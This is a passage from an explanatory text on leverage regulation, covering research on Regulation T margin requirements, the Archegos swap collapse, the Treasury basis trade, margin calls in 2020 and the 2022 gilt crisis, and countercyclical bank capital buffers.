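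To measure this, Akbas and colleagues calculated the profit from buying the tenth of companies with the best surprises and betting against the tenth with the worst. When the margin requirement was below 55%, this strategy earned 3.70% in the first two days and 3.48% over the next 60. When the requirement was above 75%, it earned 3.17% and 5.37% over the same periods. Prices therefore made about half of their adjustment in the first two days when margins were low, but only a little over a third when they were high.

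The earlier difficulty applies here too. The Federal Reserve tended to raise margins when it saw a lot of speculation, so the speculation itself might have slowed the market's reactions. If so, prices should already have reacted slowly just before each increase, when speculation was presumably at its height. Akbas and colleagues found no sign of this. They also found that high margins reduced the usual burst of trading after an announcement. A shortage of money among traders would explain this, whereas speculation should have made the burst larger.

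The Federal Reserve hasn't changed the requirement since 1974, so for later years the researchers had to use six indirect measures of how hard it is to borrow. Five gave the same result. The sixth gave the opposite result until they left out recessions.

Akbas and colleagues conclude that high margin requirements held back well-informed traders more than uninformed ones. The Federal Reserve wanted to restrain speculators who push prices away from what stocks are worth, but the requirements seem to have mainly restrained the traders who correct those prices.

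### Borrowing that moves elsewhere

A limit on one kind of loan may also do little because investors can switch to another kind. At first, investors could get around Regulation T by borrowing from a bank instead of a broker, so the Federal Reserve adopted Regulation U for banks in 1936. It extended the limits to other American lenders in 1968 and to Americans borrowing abroad in 1971.

Even a single bank could exceed the limit if the rules let it split a loan. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who buys $100 of stock with $50 borrowed from a bank, pledges the stock as security, and then takes an unsecured $30 loan from the same bank to buy more stock. The bank has now lent $80 against $100 of collateral, although the limit is 50%. Regulation U therefore requires the bank to combine the two loans. Investors can still sometimes avoid the limit by combining a broker's loan with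 a bank's in ways the rules allow, and some use derivatives such as swaps. By the 1980s, policymakers considered the margin requirement obsolete because sophisticated investors could so often avoid it.

Companies can also borrow on their shareholders' behalf. In a model by Goldberg (1985), strict margin requirements on investors encourage companies to take on more debt, which makes their shares riskier and stock prices more variable.

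*Margin regulation and volatility* (Brumm, Grill and colleagues, 2015) models a whole economy with two kinds of assets that investors can use as collateral. A regulator sets the margin for one, and the market sets it for the other. Prices in the model are much more volatile than they would be if nobody could borrow against these assets. Yet raising the margin on the regulated asset hardly changes its volatility, because investors can borrow against the other asset instead.

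For example, suppose an investor has $50 of her own and holds $60 of stocks with a 50% margin and $100 of bonds with a 20% margin. She needs $30 of her own money for the stocks and $20 for the bonds, and she borrows the other $110. If the regulator raises the margin on stocks to 70%, she can switch to $36 of stocks and $124 of bonds. The two margins still add up to $50, and she still owes $110. Her broker loans for stocks have fallen from $30 to about $11, but her leverage is still 3.2.

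In the model, raising the margin on the regulated asset can substantially reduce the volatility of the unregulated asset, and this effect is larger than the effect on the regulated asset itself. Kübler and Schmedders, two of the model's creators, link this to investors becoming much more active in the unregulated market in their summary, *Do Margin Regulation Measures Limit Excessive Leverage?* (2015). A researcher who studied only stocks would therefore miss most of the rule's effect.

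Margin requirements work much better in the model when they cover every asset and the regulator raises them in booms. This countercyclical policy strongly reduces the volatility of all assets if the extra margin is large enough. Constancio (2016), then vice-president of the European Central Bank, also called the limited scope of Regulation T a key flaw and described the evidence of its success as "at best mixed."

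The model shows how Regulation T could have had so little effect even if leverage is dangerous, but it does not prove that leverage is dangerous. Its strong link between borrowing and volatility results from how the model economy works, and a simpler explanation also fits the stock market record. By Fortune's figures, margin loans had long been only about 1–2% of the value of American stocks, so even a strict limit on them may not affect prices much, wherever the borrowing goes.

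These explanations lead to different policies. If borrowing moves to other assets, a regulator should extend the limit to them. If margin loans are too small to matter, she should look for larger sources of leverage, such as banks. We can't tell from the American record which explanation is right, because the Federal Reserve never applied one margin policy to all assets.

### Protecting investors from their own borrowing

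Whether a margin limit protects small investors, which was Rayburn's concern, is a separate question, because a limit might save people from ruin without affecting the market as a whole. The investor in the table who puts up 75% can survive a price fall that would wipe out someone who had borrowed more.

Fortune is sceptical of using margin requirements to protect investors. He thinks people who understand the risks should be free to make their own mistakes, and he notes that they can take on leverage through futures and options anyway. They can also buy stocks with a home equity loan or a credit card. The Federal Reserve's staff had already concluded in 1984 that margin requirements were inappropriate for protecting investors, ineffective as credit controls and unlikely to help with volatility.

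In 2026, American regulators abandoned a rule of this kind for day traders, who buy and sell the same security within a day. A customer who made four or more such trades in five business days usually counted as a "pattern day trader" and had to keep at least $25,000 in the account. FINRA (2026) replaced this rule with a limit on exposure during the day, which took effect on June 4, though brokers have until October 20, 2027 to adopt it. The law firm King & Spalding explains that the new limit works alongside Regulation T's initial margin.

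The broker now has to find the largest amount by which the customer's equity fell below the maintenance margin after any trade that day. Suppose a customer with equity of $10,000 buys $50,000 of stock at noon and sells it at the same price before the market closes. The stock requires a margin of $12,500, so she has a shortfall of $2,500, although she ends the day with no stock. The broker can block such a trade or calculate the shortfall at the end of the day and ask her for the money. If a customer habitually fails to pay promptly and leaves a shortfall unpaid for five business days, the broker must stop her from borrowing more for 90 days or until she has paid.

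This is a better measure of leverage than a count of trades. The old rule could restrict someone with $20,000 who made four tiny trades in a week. Someone with $30,000 met the minimum however reckless her trades were, although a separate limit applied to their size. Most people who commented on the change supported it, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Inc.; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2026). Some said the $25,000 minimum favoured the rich. Others complained that the rule, which was meant to protect customers, had exposed them to larger losses because they held on to losing positions overnight to avoid being counted as day traders.

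FINRA also argued that one of the main reasons for the old rule had largely disappeared. Frequent traders used to lose much of their return to commissions, but many brokers no longer charge them. One opponent replied that commission-free trading may harm inexperienced investors by encouraging them to trade, and that social media personalities now urge young people to speculate. The studies of Regulation T can't settle this argument, because they measure prices and trading volumes, not what happened to customers' savings.

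### Which aims the evidence supports

The evidence is clearest for the aim of reducing borrowing. Even the studies that found no effect on volatility found that higher margins reduced loans from brokers, and Jylhä's results suggest that the requirements constrained investors. But nobody has shown that total borrowing fell by as much as broker loans did. Congress believed that the money would go to factories instead, but this assumed a fixed pool of credit, an idea few economists now accept.

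The evidence that margin requirements made prices calmer is weak. Hardouvelis's original result disappeared after Hsieh and Miller's corrections, and the comparisons between individual stocks show no sign that margin loans made them more volatile. Forced selling could still make an occasional crash much worse, as Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model predicts, without much effect on the monthly volatility that most of these studies measured. The sample includes only one crash on the scale of 1987, so researchers have had little chance to test this.

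This research has mostly not tested whether margin rules protect investors. Fortune sees a more modest use for a fixed requirement, which is to stop brokers from competing for customers by offering ever larger loans. A minimum that applies to all brokers can do this even if the Federal Reserve never changes it, so we can learn little from the 22 adjustments about whether it works.

To find out whether Regulation T made the market safer, a regulator would have needed to track the borrowing that moved elsewhere as well as the loans the rule restricts, and to measure the harm directly. If she had looked only at the restricted loans, she would have judged the rule a success.

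## Finding hidden leverage: derivatives and the collapse of Archegos

Investors can use swaps to get around Regulation T. Bill Hwang's family office, Archegos Capital Management, did this on a large scale, and its collapse in March 2021 cost its banks about $10 billion. A family office invests one family's money instead of outside clients'. At its peak, Archegos had more than $160 billion of exposure. It made most of its bets on rising stocks through swaps with about a dozen banks and brokers, each of which could see only its own share of those bets.

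### How a total return swap works

In a total return swap on a stock, a bank pays its client what the client would have gained by owning the stock, and the client pays the bank interest plus whatever the client would have lost. Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for the bank's board, gives the example of a client who has $5,000 and wants exposure to $25,000 of stock.

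1. The client deposits $5,000 with the bank as initial margin, which is 20% of the position.
2. The bank usually buys $25,000 of the stock to protect itself. It owns these shares, and the client owns only the contract.
3. If the stock rises to $28,000, the bank owes the client $3,000, which it has gained on its own shares. If the stock falls to $22,000, the client owes the bank $3,000, which makes up for the bank's loss.
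4. The client pays interest on the original $25,000 in either case.

The two sides settle gains and losses while the contract is running. Each day, the side that has gained can demand that amount from the other, a payment called variation margin. The bank keeps the initial margin in case the client stops paying, because the bank would then be left with shares that have fallen in price and may fall further while it sells them.

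The client has a leverage of 5, just as if it had borrowed $20,000 and bought the stock. But Regulation T limits loans for buying stock, and this client has neither borrowed money nor bought stock. Archegos's ordinary share purchases at Credit Suisse went through an American subsidiary, where a FINRA rule effectively set a minimum margin of 15%. Its swaps were with the bank's London subsidiaries, and the bank and Archegos negotiated the margin on them.

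The swaps also kept Archegos out of public filings. American investors generally have to disclose a stake of more than 5% in a listed company, but the banks owned the shares behind the swaps. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2022), Archegos usually switched from shares to swaps as it approached 5% of a company, and its chief risk officer sent out a daily report to make sure it never exceeded that threshold. As a family office, Archegos was also exempt from many of the reports that hedge funds must file with regulators.

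### How modest positions add up

Suppose a client with $800 million of equity wants exposure to a company worth $10 billion. The client enters a swap on $600 million of the stock with each of six banks, at an initial margin of 20%. Each bank knows the client's equity but assumes that its swap is the client's only position.

| | What one bank sees | The client's total |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | $600 million | $3.6 billion |
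| Share of the company | 6% | 36% |
| Exposure divided by the client's equity | 0.75 | 4.5 |
| Equity left after posting initial margin | $680 million | $80 million |
| Price fall that uses up what is left | None | 2.2% |
| Trading days needed to sell at $40 million a day | 15 | 90 |

A 2.2% fall in the share price costs the client $80 million and leaves it with no money for further margin calls, yet to any one bank the client looks able to pay even if the company becomes worthless. If the price falls any further, the client defaults and six banks try to sell 36% of the company. Each holds $120 million of initial margin, enough to cover a further fall of about 20%. That might be plenty for one bank selling over three weeks, but it could easily be too little for six banks that are all trying to sell first.

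### How Archegos grew

Hwang ran hedge funds until 2012, when his firm pleaded guilty in an insider trading case. He returned his investors' money and turned the firm into Archegos. The table shows its growth. The figures for the first three dates come from the SEC, and those for the last date are what Archegos told its banks. Gross exposure includes bets on both rising and falling prices.

| Date | Equity | Gross exposure | Leverage |
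|---|---|---|---|
| March 31, 2020 | $1.6 billion | $10.2 billion | 6.4 |
| January 1, 2021 | $7.7 billion | $54 billion | 7.0 |
| March 22, 2021 | $36 billion | $160 billion | 4.4 |
| March 25, 2021 (evening) | $9–10 billion | $120 billion | 12–13 |

Part of this growth was self-reinforcing. When Archegos entered into a swap, the bank bought the stock, which helped push up its price. Archegos could then collect its gains and use them as margin for more swaps. Between July 2020 and March 22, 2021, its exposure to the media company ViacomCBS grew from 49 million shares to 286 million, while the price rose from about $24 to $100. The price rise after January 1 alone earned Archegos about $12 billion on the exposure it held on that date, more than its entire equity at the time.

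The SEC alleged that Hwang was pushing up prices on purpose. Archegos often accounted for more than 20% of a day's trading in one of its main stocks, and sometimes more than 40%. When an analyst asked him in June 2020 whether a rise in ViacomCBS was a sign of strength, Hwang replied, "No. It is a sign of me buying."

This resembles the pyramiding that Congress worried about in 1934. Researchers later found little evidence of it across the stock market, but one leveraged buyer can dominate trading in a few companies' shares. By late March 2021, Archegos had exposure, by its own estimates, to more than half of ViacomCBS's shares and more than 70% of the shares of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company.

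Archegos's leverage would have been a poor warning. It fell from 7 to 4.4 in the months before the collapse, because rising prices increased equity faster than exposure, and then almost tripled in three days. Much of the firm's equity at the peak was gains it could not have turned into cash, because selling on that scale would have driven prices back down.

Several banks asked Archegos about the rest of its portfolio. According to the SEC, Archegos's chief risk officer repeatedly told them that its largest position was 35% of its equity, although the true figure was 80% in October 2020 and over 60% the following January. In February 2021 an employee at one bank noticed that the largest disclosed owners of GSX were other banks, which suggested that they had bought the shares to hedge swaps. The employee feared that Archegos might have exposure to almost 20% of the company, when its actual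 exposure was about 59%. Archegos's head trader suggested that the swaps belonged to other investors, and the bank let Archegos add to its position.

Limits at individual banks did little to stop this. When one bank would not take on more exposure to GSX, Hwang persuaded another investment firm to move its GSX position away from that bank, which made room for his.

### The last week of March 2021

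ViacomCBS tried to take advantage of its high share price by selling new shares, but investors weren't keen to buy them. The table combines accounts from the SEC and Credit Suisse's report.

| Date | Archegos's equity at the end of the day | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 22 | $36.2 billion | After the market closes, ViacomCBS announces a $3 billion share sale |
| Tuesday, March 23 | $32.7 billion | ViacomCBS falls by about 10%, and Archegos adds $2.6 billion of positions to support prices |
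| Wednesday, March 24 | $16.9 billion | Its main stocks fall sharply, and it starts telling banks that it can't meet the next day's margin calls of $10.7 billion |
| Thursday, March 25 | $9.2 billion | It asks its banks to hold off while it sells slowly, and they decline |
| Friday, March 26 | – | Credit Suisse delivers its default notice and starts selling |

On Saturday the banks discussed selling together under an independent referee, who would have told each bank how much it could sell. Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and Deutsche Bank decided against it. Credit Suisse, UBS and Nomura agreed on Sunday to coordinate their sales. Credit Suisse was still selling in April, and by April 23 ViacomCBS shares were below $42.

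Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion, Nomura $2.9 billion, Morgan Stanley about $1 billion and UBS $774 million. Deutsche Bank, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs reported negligible losses. The banks that lost little may have had better terms or sold sooner, but these figures don't show which.

### What Credit Suisse knew

Until 2019, Archegos's swap margins at Credit Suisse averaged about 20%. Archegos then asked for lower margins, saying another bank charged less, and Credit Suisse cut its standard rate to 7.5%. At the time, the swaps were mainly bets on falling prices and partly offset the shares Archegos had bought through the bank. In 2020 Archegos moved its bets on rising prices into swaps, where margins were now lower, but the bank did not restore the old rate.

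The margin was also static, meaning the bank fixed it in dollars at the start of a contract that typically lasted two years. At a rate of 7.5%, a $100 position requires $7.50. If the stock doubles, the same $7.50 is 3.75% of the position, and leverage rises from 13 to 27. Dynamic margining, which recalculates the requirement as prices and risks change, would require at least another $7.50.

Archegos's average swap margin at Credit Suisse had fallen to 5.9% by September 2020. It rose to 9.4% by March 23, 2021, after the bank charged more for some new trades and obtained another $500 million. *Credit Suisse held just 10% margin against Archegos book*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, gave a similar figure. It also put Archegos's leverage at Goldman Sachs at four or five, which implies a margin of 20–25%. Archegos told Credit Suisse that its other banks charged 15–20% and used dynamic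 margining, but Archegos isn't a reliable source, and in 2019 it had bargained by citing another bank's supposedly lower rates.

Credit Suisse could have reduced the problem cheaply. In August 2020, its engineers proposed a $150,000 software change that would have let it raise margins on these swaps periodically, according to Risk.net's *Archegos report details margin failings at Credit Suisse*. The bank never approved the change, and Archegos would also have had to agree to the new terms.

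The bank had limits on how much it was prepared to lose if Archegos defaulted, and Archegos exceeded them for most of the year before it collapsed. One limit capped potential exposure, an estimate of the bank's largest loss in all but the worst 5% of cases, at $20 million. By August 2020 the estimate was almost $530 million. Another capped the estimated loss in a severe market crash at $250 million. In July 2020 that estimate was $828 million.

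Credit Suisse responded by testing Archegos against a milder scenario, "Bad Week", but Archegos exceeded the limit for that scenario too. In February 2021 the bank raised the limits to $50 million and $500 million, shortly after its analysts lowered Archegos's credit rating.

Its staff had some reason to distrust the potential exposure figures, which had become erratic after a change of model. On March 5, three weeks before the default, the figure was about $220,000. But the crash estimates, which staff considered more useful, were over the limit almost every week from July 2020.

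In February 2021 Credit Suisse's engineers calculated that Archegos would owe another $3 billion of margin if its swaps had to meet the same rules as its share purchases. The head of the risk team in that business, who had previously worked in sales, asked for a less demanding proposal, which would have required about $1.3 billion. Archegos kept putting off its reply. Between March 11 and 19 it withdrew $2.4 billion of its gains, and the bank approved every payment.

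Credit Suisse's report accepts that the bank owed Archegos this money. But the bank never used its right to demand more initial margin at three days' notice. finews.asia's *Finma Tells CS to Refer to Compliance Manual Again* gives a harsher account, in which the bank paid without checking whether it had to.

Fear of losing the client explains much of this. When a colleague suggested asking Archegos for $1 billion, the head of the risk team objected that this was "pretty much asking them to move their business." The bank had earned about $16 million in revenue from that business in 2020, and its eventual loss was more than 300 times that. FINMA (2023), the Swiss financial regulator, found that the bank's own position from the relationship reached $24 billion, more than half of the group's equity and four times the position of its next-largest hedge fund client. The head of the investment bank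 and the head of risk for the whole group could not recall hearing of Archegos before the evening of March 24.

### Would a higher margin rule have helped?

The collapse involved three separate failures. The rules for stock loans didn't cover swaps, the banks couldn't see Archegos's total position in each company, and Credit Suisse ignored much of what it could see. A higher minimum margin would have helped with all three, to different extents.

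It would have helped most with the gap in the rules. Credit Suisse's margin on Archegos's share purchases, which were subject to a legal minimum, never fell below 15%, while its average margin on swaps, which the bank could set itself, fell below 6%.

On March 23 the bank had gross exposure of $27 billion and an average margin of 9.6%, or about $2.6 billion. By a rough estimate, a margin of 20% would have given it another $2.8 billion and cut its loss from $5.5 billion to about $2.7 billion. It would have needed a margin of about 30% to avoid any loss. These estimates assume the same positions and the same fall in prices, but higher margins would probably have made Archegos's positions smaller and the fall less severe. Risk.net similarly reported that dynamic margining and the software change could have saved $3 billion.

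A margin rule can also limit a client's total leverage without anyone knowing the total, because the client can't pledge the same dollar to two banks. If every bank requires 20% margin, the client's exposure can't exceed five times its equity, however many banks it uses. But the client in the example met this requirement and still had exposure to 36% of one company.

A flat margin requirement also allows more exposure as a fund's equity grows. By Archegos's own figures, a 20% requirement at every bank would have limited it to about $38 billion of exposure on January 1, 2021, when it had $54 billion. By March 22, its equity had grown so much that the same rule would have allowed about $180 billion, more than its actual exposure. If the rule had applied from the start, Archegos might never have pushed the prices of its stocks so high. But once prices had risen, a 20% requirement would not have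 restrained it, while a 50% requirement like that of Regulation T would have allowed only $72 billion.

A flat rate therefore does little about concentration, which Archegos worked hardest to hide. Credit Suisse roughly knew Archegos's overall leverage because Archegos reported it. Archegos had also told the bank that its positions elsewhere were similar, but the bank didn't know how much exposure Archegos had to each company through other banks. A regulator could require extra margin when a position is large relative to the company or to the daily trading in its shares. But a bank that sees a position worth 6% of a company would set the margin for 6%, even if the client's total is 36%, so someone has to add up the client's positions across banks.

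European regulators had data that would have helped. *Leverage and derivatives* (2022), a study by ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, tracked the steep increase in Archegos's concentrated positions in February and March 2021, using the reports that European firms must file on their derivatives. But the study came a year later. According to Risk.net's *Emir data may have exposed Archegos, but not in real time*, the lending banks could not see the derivatives reports, and risk officers doubted that the data would prevent another such collapse.

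A legal minimum margin would also have reduced the harm from Credit Suisse's willingness to ignore its own limits. Its staff could not have waived the rule to please a client, and Archegos could not have threatened to move its business to a bank that required less. This is the modest role Peter Fortune saw for a fixed stock margin. But no minimum is high enough for every client, so a bank still has to act on its own warnings when a client's risks call for more margin. Regulators had already tried to involve senior managers. American rules required the board or chief executive of a swap dealer to review quarterly reports on its risks, as Risk.net's opinion piece *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out.

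### Prosecutions and new rules

Prosecutors charged Hwang and his former chief financial officer, Patrick Halligan, in April 2022 (Associated Press, 2022). The head trader and the chief risk officer pleaded guilty and cooperated. In July 2024 a jury in New York convicted Hwang and Halligan of fraud and other crimes. A judge sentenced Hwang to 18 years in prison that November, and Halligan to eight years in January 2025.

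Credit Suisse ousted nine executives and recouped about $70 million in pay, according to Bloomberg. After UBS bought the bank in 2023, regulators fined UBS $387 million for Credit Suisse's failures, according to The Trade's *UBS hit with $387 million in combined penalties*. Credit Suisse's loss from Archegos was a much larger punishment than these penalties, which equaled about 7% of it.

Some of the missing rules were already due to take effect when Archegos collapsed. Large economies had been phasing in minimum margins for privately negotiated swaps since 2016, starting with the biggest banks. The requirement reached funds with more than about $50 billion of such contracts in September 2021, six months too late to cover Archegos. In November 2021, American dealers also had to start reporting swaps on individual stocks to data repositories that regulators can search. The public can see the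 trades but not the clients' names.

In December 2021 the SEC went further and proposed that anyone with a very large swap position linked to one company should have to disclose it publicly by the next business day. This would have let a bank see how much exposure its client had elsewhere without relying on the client's honesty. Investors objected that rivals could copy their trades or bet against them. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so American banks still mostly have to ask clients about their other swaps.

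The Financial Stability Board published its own recommendations on leverage outside banks in general in July 2025. It asked governments to close gaps in their data and to consider measures such as minimum margins and haircuts, direct limits on funds' leverage and extra requirements for concentrated positions. It also wanted leveraged funds to tell their lenders more. The recommendations aren't binding, and each country can choose which measures suit its markets.

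### Hedge funds and the Treasury basis trade

Much of the current concern is about a trade in US government bonds, which are far safer and easier to sell than shares in GSX. A Treasury bond often costs slightly less than its price in a futures contract, which is an agreement to trade the bond later at a set price. In the basis trade, a hedge fund buys the bond, sells the futures contract and earns the small difference, called the basis. The fund loses little if bond prices fall, because it gains about as much on the futures contract as it loses on the bond.

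The difference is so small that the trade is worthwhile only with a lot of borrowed money. For a $100 position, the fund puts up $1 of its own money and borrows $99 through repo, using the bond as security. If the position earns 0.1% after borrowing costs, the fund makes 10 cents, which is a 10% return on its $1 but would be a poor return on $100.

With a haircut of 1%, each dollar of the fund's money supports $100 of bonds. At this leverage, a very small change can start a margin spiral. If lenders raise the haircut to 2%, a fund at its limit has to sell half its bonds. The fund also needs cash to post margin on its futures whenever bond prices rise, even though its bonds have gained value too. In March 2020 hedge funds were among the investors who rushed to sell Treasuries, and the Federal Reserve had to buy huge amounts to calm the market.

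Lenders have often accepted Treasuries with no haircut, which puts no limit on leverage. A margin rule that set a minimum haircut would limit it, but would also make the basis trade less profitable. Hedge funds that do the trade help finance the US government by holding bonds that others would rather not hold, so a high minimum could raise the government's borrowing costs.

An SEC rule would move much of this lending into clearing houses, which stand between borrower and lender and collect margin from their members. A clearing house can see the positions a fund has spread across several lenders if those positions all go through it. In February 2025 the SEC postponed the repo part of the rule until June 2027.

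## Making the limit bind before a crisis and not during it

If lenders raise the haircut on the basis trade, they will probably do so when markets are already in trouble. Economists call a limit procyclical if it loosens in good times and tightens in bad ones, which makes the swings between them larger. A regulator therefore has to decide when a limit should bind as well as how strict it should be.

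### A margin that doubles with volatility

Clearing houses usually base initial margin on how much prices have been varying. Suppose one sets margin at three times daily volatility. In a calm market with volatility of 1%, the margin is 3%. A fund with $50 million of its own money buys $1 billion of futures, which gives it a leverage of 20. It posts $30 million as margin and keeps $20 million in cash.

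Prices then fall by 1% and volatility doubles. The fund owes $10 million of variation margin for its loss. The initial margin rate rises to 6%. The position is now worth $990 million, so the fund must post $59.4 million of initial margin, which is $29.4 million more than before. The total call is $39.4 million, almost twice its cash. Its remaining equity of $40 million supports only $667 million of futures at the new rate, so it has to sell $323 million, about a third of its position. At the old rate of 3%, it could have covered its loss from cash without selling anything.

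The clearing house could instead set a floor that keeps margins higher in calm markets. The table compares three rules for a fund that always posts $30 million of its $50 million as margin.

| | 3%, rising to 6% | Floor of 4.5%, rising to 6% | Always 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the calm market | $1,000 million | $667 million | $500 million |
| Leverage | 20 | 13.3 | 10 |
| Cash call after the shock | $39.4 million | $16.3 million | $4.7 million |
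| Forced sale | $323 million | None | None |

With the floor, the fund's position and profit are both a third smaller while the market stays calm. The floor helps only if the fund keeps some cash, because a fund that posts everything it has would still need to sell after any loss.

### The margin calls of March 2020

When the pandemic hit markets in 2020, clearing houses' daily calls for variation margin rose from about $25 billion in February to $140 billion on March 9, and exceeded $100 billion on at least five more days in March, according to *Review of margining practices* (2022). The Basel Committee, CPMI (an international committee on payment and clearing systems) and IOSCO (a body of securities regulators) drew on surveys of clearing houses, banks, brokers and their clients for the review.

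Unlike variation margin, initial margin stays at the clearing house, so an increase takes cash and collateral away from both sides. Initial margin rose by about $300 billion, or 40%, between the end of February and the middle of March.

Most of the increase in margin came from volatility and the way the models responded to it, rather than from traders taking larger positions. Clearing houses recalculated the margin on the positions open at the start of March as if nobody had traded since, and it rose about as much as actual margin did. Margins on some benchmark contracts more than doubled in the first quarter, according to Markets Media's *Initial margin requirements doubled in first quarter*. But margins generally rose by a smaller percentage than volatility did, so the worked example is harsher than the typical case.

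For comparison, most large banks use a standard model, designed to respond slowly, to set initial margin on derivatives that don't go through a clearing house. Collateral posted under these rules rose only slightly, from an average of $47.5 billion in February to $50.7 billion in March. This stability left banks less protected. In February, the day's gain on a portfolio exceeded the margin the bank held against it less than 1% of the time, by under $5 million on average. In March this happened more than 5% of the time, and the average excess was over $100 million. If the other side had defaulted on such a day, the bank could have lost the excess.

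The survey evidence that margin calls caused fire sales is fairly weak. More than half of the clients reported that margin did not significantly increase their need for cash, and clients generally avoided selling in a hurry. However, the Basel Committee, CPMI and IOSCO attribute part of this calm to central banks' support for the markets at the time, and nobody knows what effect the same margin calls would have had without it.

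### The gilt crisis of September 2022

Two and a half years later, margin and collateral calls clearly did force sales of gilts, which are British government bonds. Many British pension schemes promise their members a set income decades ahead. When interest rates fall, that promise becomes more expensive to keep, so the schemes hold long-dated gilts, which gain value at the same time. Many schemes also had deficits, which they hoped to close by owning shares. Liability-driven investment (LDI) funds let them hold both gilts and shares by buying the gilts partly with borrowed money.

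Suppose an LDI fund has £100 million of its own money and holds £300 million of gilts, which lose about 20% of their value when yields rise by 1 percentage point. In late September 2022, after the government announced its growth plan, the yield on 30-year gilts rose by 1.3 points in a few days. The fund would lose 26% of £300 million, or £78 million, and its leverage would jump from 3 to about 10. It would have to sell £156 million of its remaining £222 million of gilts to bring its leverage back to 3 without raising new money.

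The pension schemes were not running out of money, but they couldn't move it to their LDI funds fast enough. Breeden (2022) explains in *Risks from leverage*, a Bank of England speech, that a lasting rise in interest rates improved the schemes' finances, so they generally had good reason to support the funds. The problem was worst in pooled funds, which manage one pot of assets for many small schemes and made up 10–15% of the LDI market. These schemes typically had a week or two to pay in more, and they could choose to let the fund fail. Pooled funds therefore had to sell gilts when few people wanted to buy, which threatened to push prices down further and force more sales.

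The Bank of England started buying long-dated gilts on September 28 and bought £19.3 billion over 13 days. According to Breeden, LDI funds raised over £40 billion in that time and sold over £30 billion of gilts, which greatly reduced their leverage. The Bank had already run a stress simulation of LDI funds in 2018 and worked with other regulators on monitoring them, but the funds still entered the crisis with too little readily available cash.

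### A buffer that funds may use

In March 2023 the Bank's FPC recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 250 basis points, or 2.5 percentage points. The Bank of England's *Bank staff paper* (2023) splits this into two parts:

- About 170 basis points cover a market-wide shock, based on a five-day rise in yields that staff expect once in 100 years. This is similar in size to the 2022 shock.
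- About 80 basis points cover ordinary risks. Over the past ten years, only 0.2% of five-day moves in index-linked gilt yields had been larger.

A fund must hold the full 250 in normal times but may draw on it in a crisis. If it uses up the 170, it still has 80 to keep operating while its investors send more money. The standard assumes they can do so within five days, and funds with slower investors should hold more. In *Market oversight how well pension schemes are prepared for LDI risk*, the Pensions Regulator also expects a separate buffer for day-to-day changes, so that a fund doesn't fall below 250 in an ordinary week.

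This standard works much like a leverage cap. In the example, a rise of 250 basis points cuts the value of the gilts by roughly half, so a fund with leverage above 2 would lose all its equity. (The true threshold is somewhat higher, because bond prices fall more slowly as yields rise.) A fund can have more leverage if its investors have already authorised it to use their other assets. The pension schemes bear the cost, because they have to keep money in safe, liquid assets instead of investing it in shares.

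The choice of shock is the weakest part of the standard. The four-day rise in yields in 2022 was more than twice as large as any other since 2000. A regulator who in 2021 had based the shock on the largest four-day rise since 2000 would have prepared for less than half of the 2022 rise.

### Slower margins and better preparation

Most clearing houses already use some tool to slow increases in margin. They may set a floor, collect extra in calm times, or include a past crisis in the data behind the model. About 40% also reported a limit on how fast they are willing to let margin rise, and these limits ranged from 25% to 80% over five days. The futures fund in the first example has $20 million, which is just enough to pay the call of about $17 million if margin rises by 25%, but not the call of over $33 million if it rises by 80%.

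Borrowers can also prepare for calls, but many have had trouble predicting them. Only 46% of the banks and brokers surveyed said they had the data and tools to estimate a clearing house's call before it arrived. About a fifth of clearing houses let users test how margin would change if volatility rose. In January 2025 the three international bodies published final proposals to make margin more predictable (IOSCO, 2025). Better forecasts cost little, but a fund that foresees a call still needs the cash to pay it. It can hold the cash or arrange in advance for someone else to supply it, as the pension schemes now do.

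### When to raise bank capital

Capital rules can make a bank cut lending in a recession, because losses push its capital towards the minimum just when borrowers most need credit. The countercyclical buffer is meant to prevent this, but regulators need a way to recognise a dangerous boom in time to raise it.

The Basel Committee's guide is the credit-to-GDP gap, which is the ratio of private credit to GDP minus its long-term trend. If households and firms owe 150% of GDP and the trend is 144%, the gap is 6 points. The suggested buffer is zero up to a gap of 2 points and 2.5% of risk-weighted assets from 10 points upwards. In between it rises in a straight line:

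Buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) ÷ 8

A gap of 6 therefore suggests a buffer of 1.25%.

Drehmann and Tsatsaronis, in *The credit-to-GDP gap and countercyclical capital buffers*, compared the gap with five other warning signs, including credit growth and property prices, in 26 countries from 1980 to 2012. The gap was the best single predictor of banking crises two to five years ahead, early enough for banks to build up capital. Closer to a crisis, the share of income that borrowers spend on debt payments was a better predictor. In emerging economies the gap was less reliable, and barely better than chance more than three years ahead.

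The gap can also mislead. During a long boom, the trend catches up with the ratio, so the gap shrinks even though the debt remains. In the Netherlands it signalled danger from 1998 to 2004, but the crisis came in 2008. The ratio can also rise because GDP has fallen, and following the gap would then mean raising the buffer in a recession. Critics noted that the gap tends to be high when growth is low. Drehmann and Tsatsaronis reply that this correlation is weak, at −0.08 across 53 countries, and disappears without the years after a crisis and the periods when the suggested buffer would have been zero.

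The trend is uncertain because regulators have to calculate it without knowing what credit will do next. Researchers have tried to fix such problems, but Central Banking's *BIS economists test fixes for credit-to-GDP gap* reports that the fixes have drawbacks too.

For these reasons, the Basel rules treat the gap as a guide and leave the decision to national regulators. The Bank of England, for example, adopted 18 core indicators. A mechanical rule would make it harder for banks and politicians to talk a regulator out of raising the buffer, but it would sometimes raise the buffer at the wrong time. The gap is also a poor signal for when to release the buffer. Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis find that credit spreads, the extra interest that risky borrowers pay, are better because they rise as soon as banks are in distress.

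No credit indicator could have predicted the pandemic. Several countries have since adopted a "positive neutral" buffer, which stays above zero even when credit looks normal, so that regulators have something to release after any kind of shock. Britain's, for example, is normally 2%. With this buffer, regulators rely less on forecasts, but banks have to hold the extra capital in ordinary years too.

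### Why banks leave their buffers unused

Banks also have buffers that they may use without waiting for a regulator to release them, such as the standard buffer of 2.5% of risk-weighted assets. In 2020 the Basel Committee and national supervisors encouraged banks to use these buffers to keep lending. Most banks never needed to, because governments were supporting their borrowers, but several studies suggest that banks with little capital to spare held back on lending.

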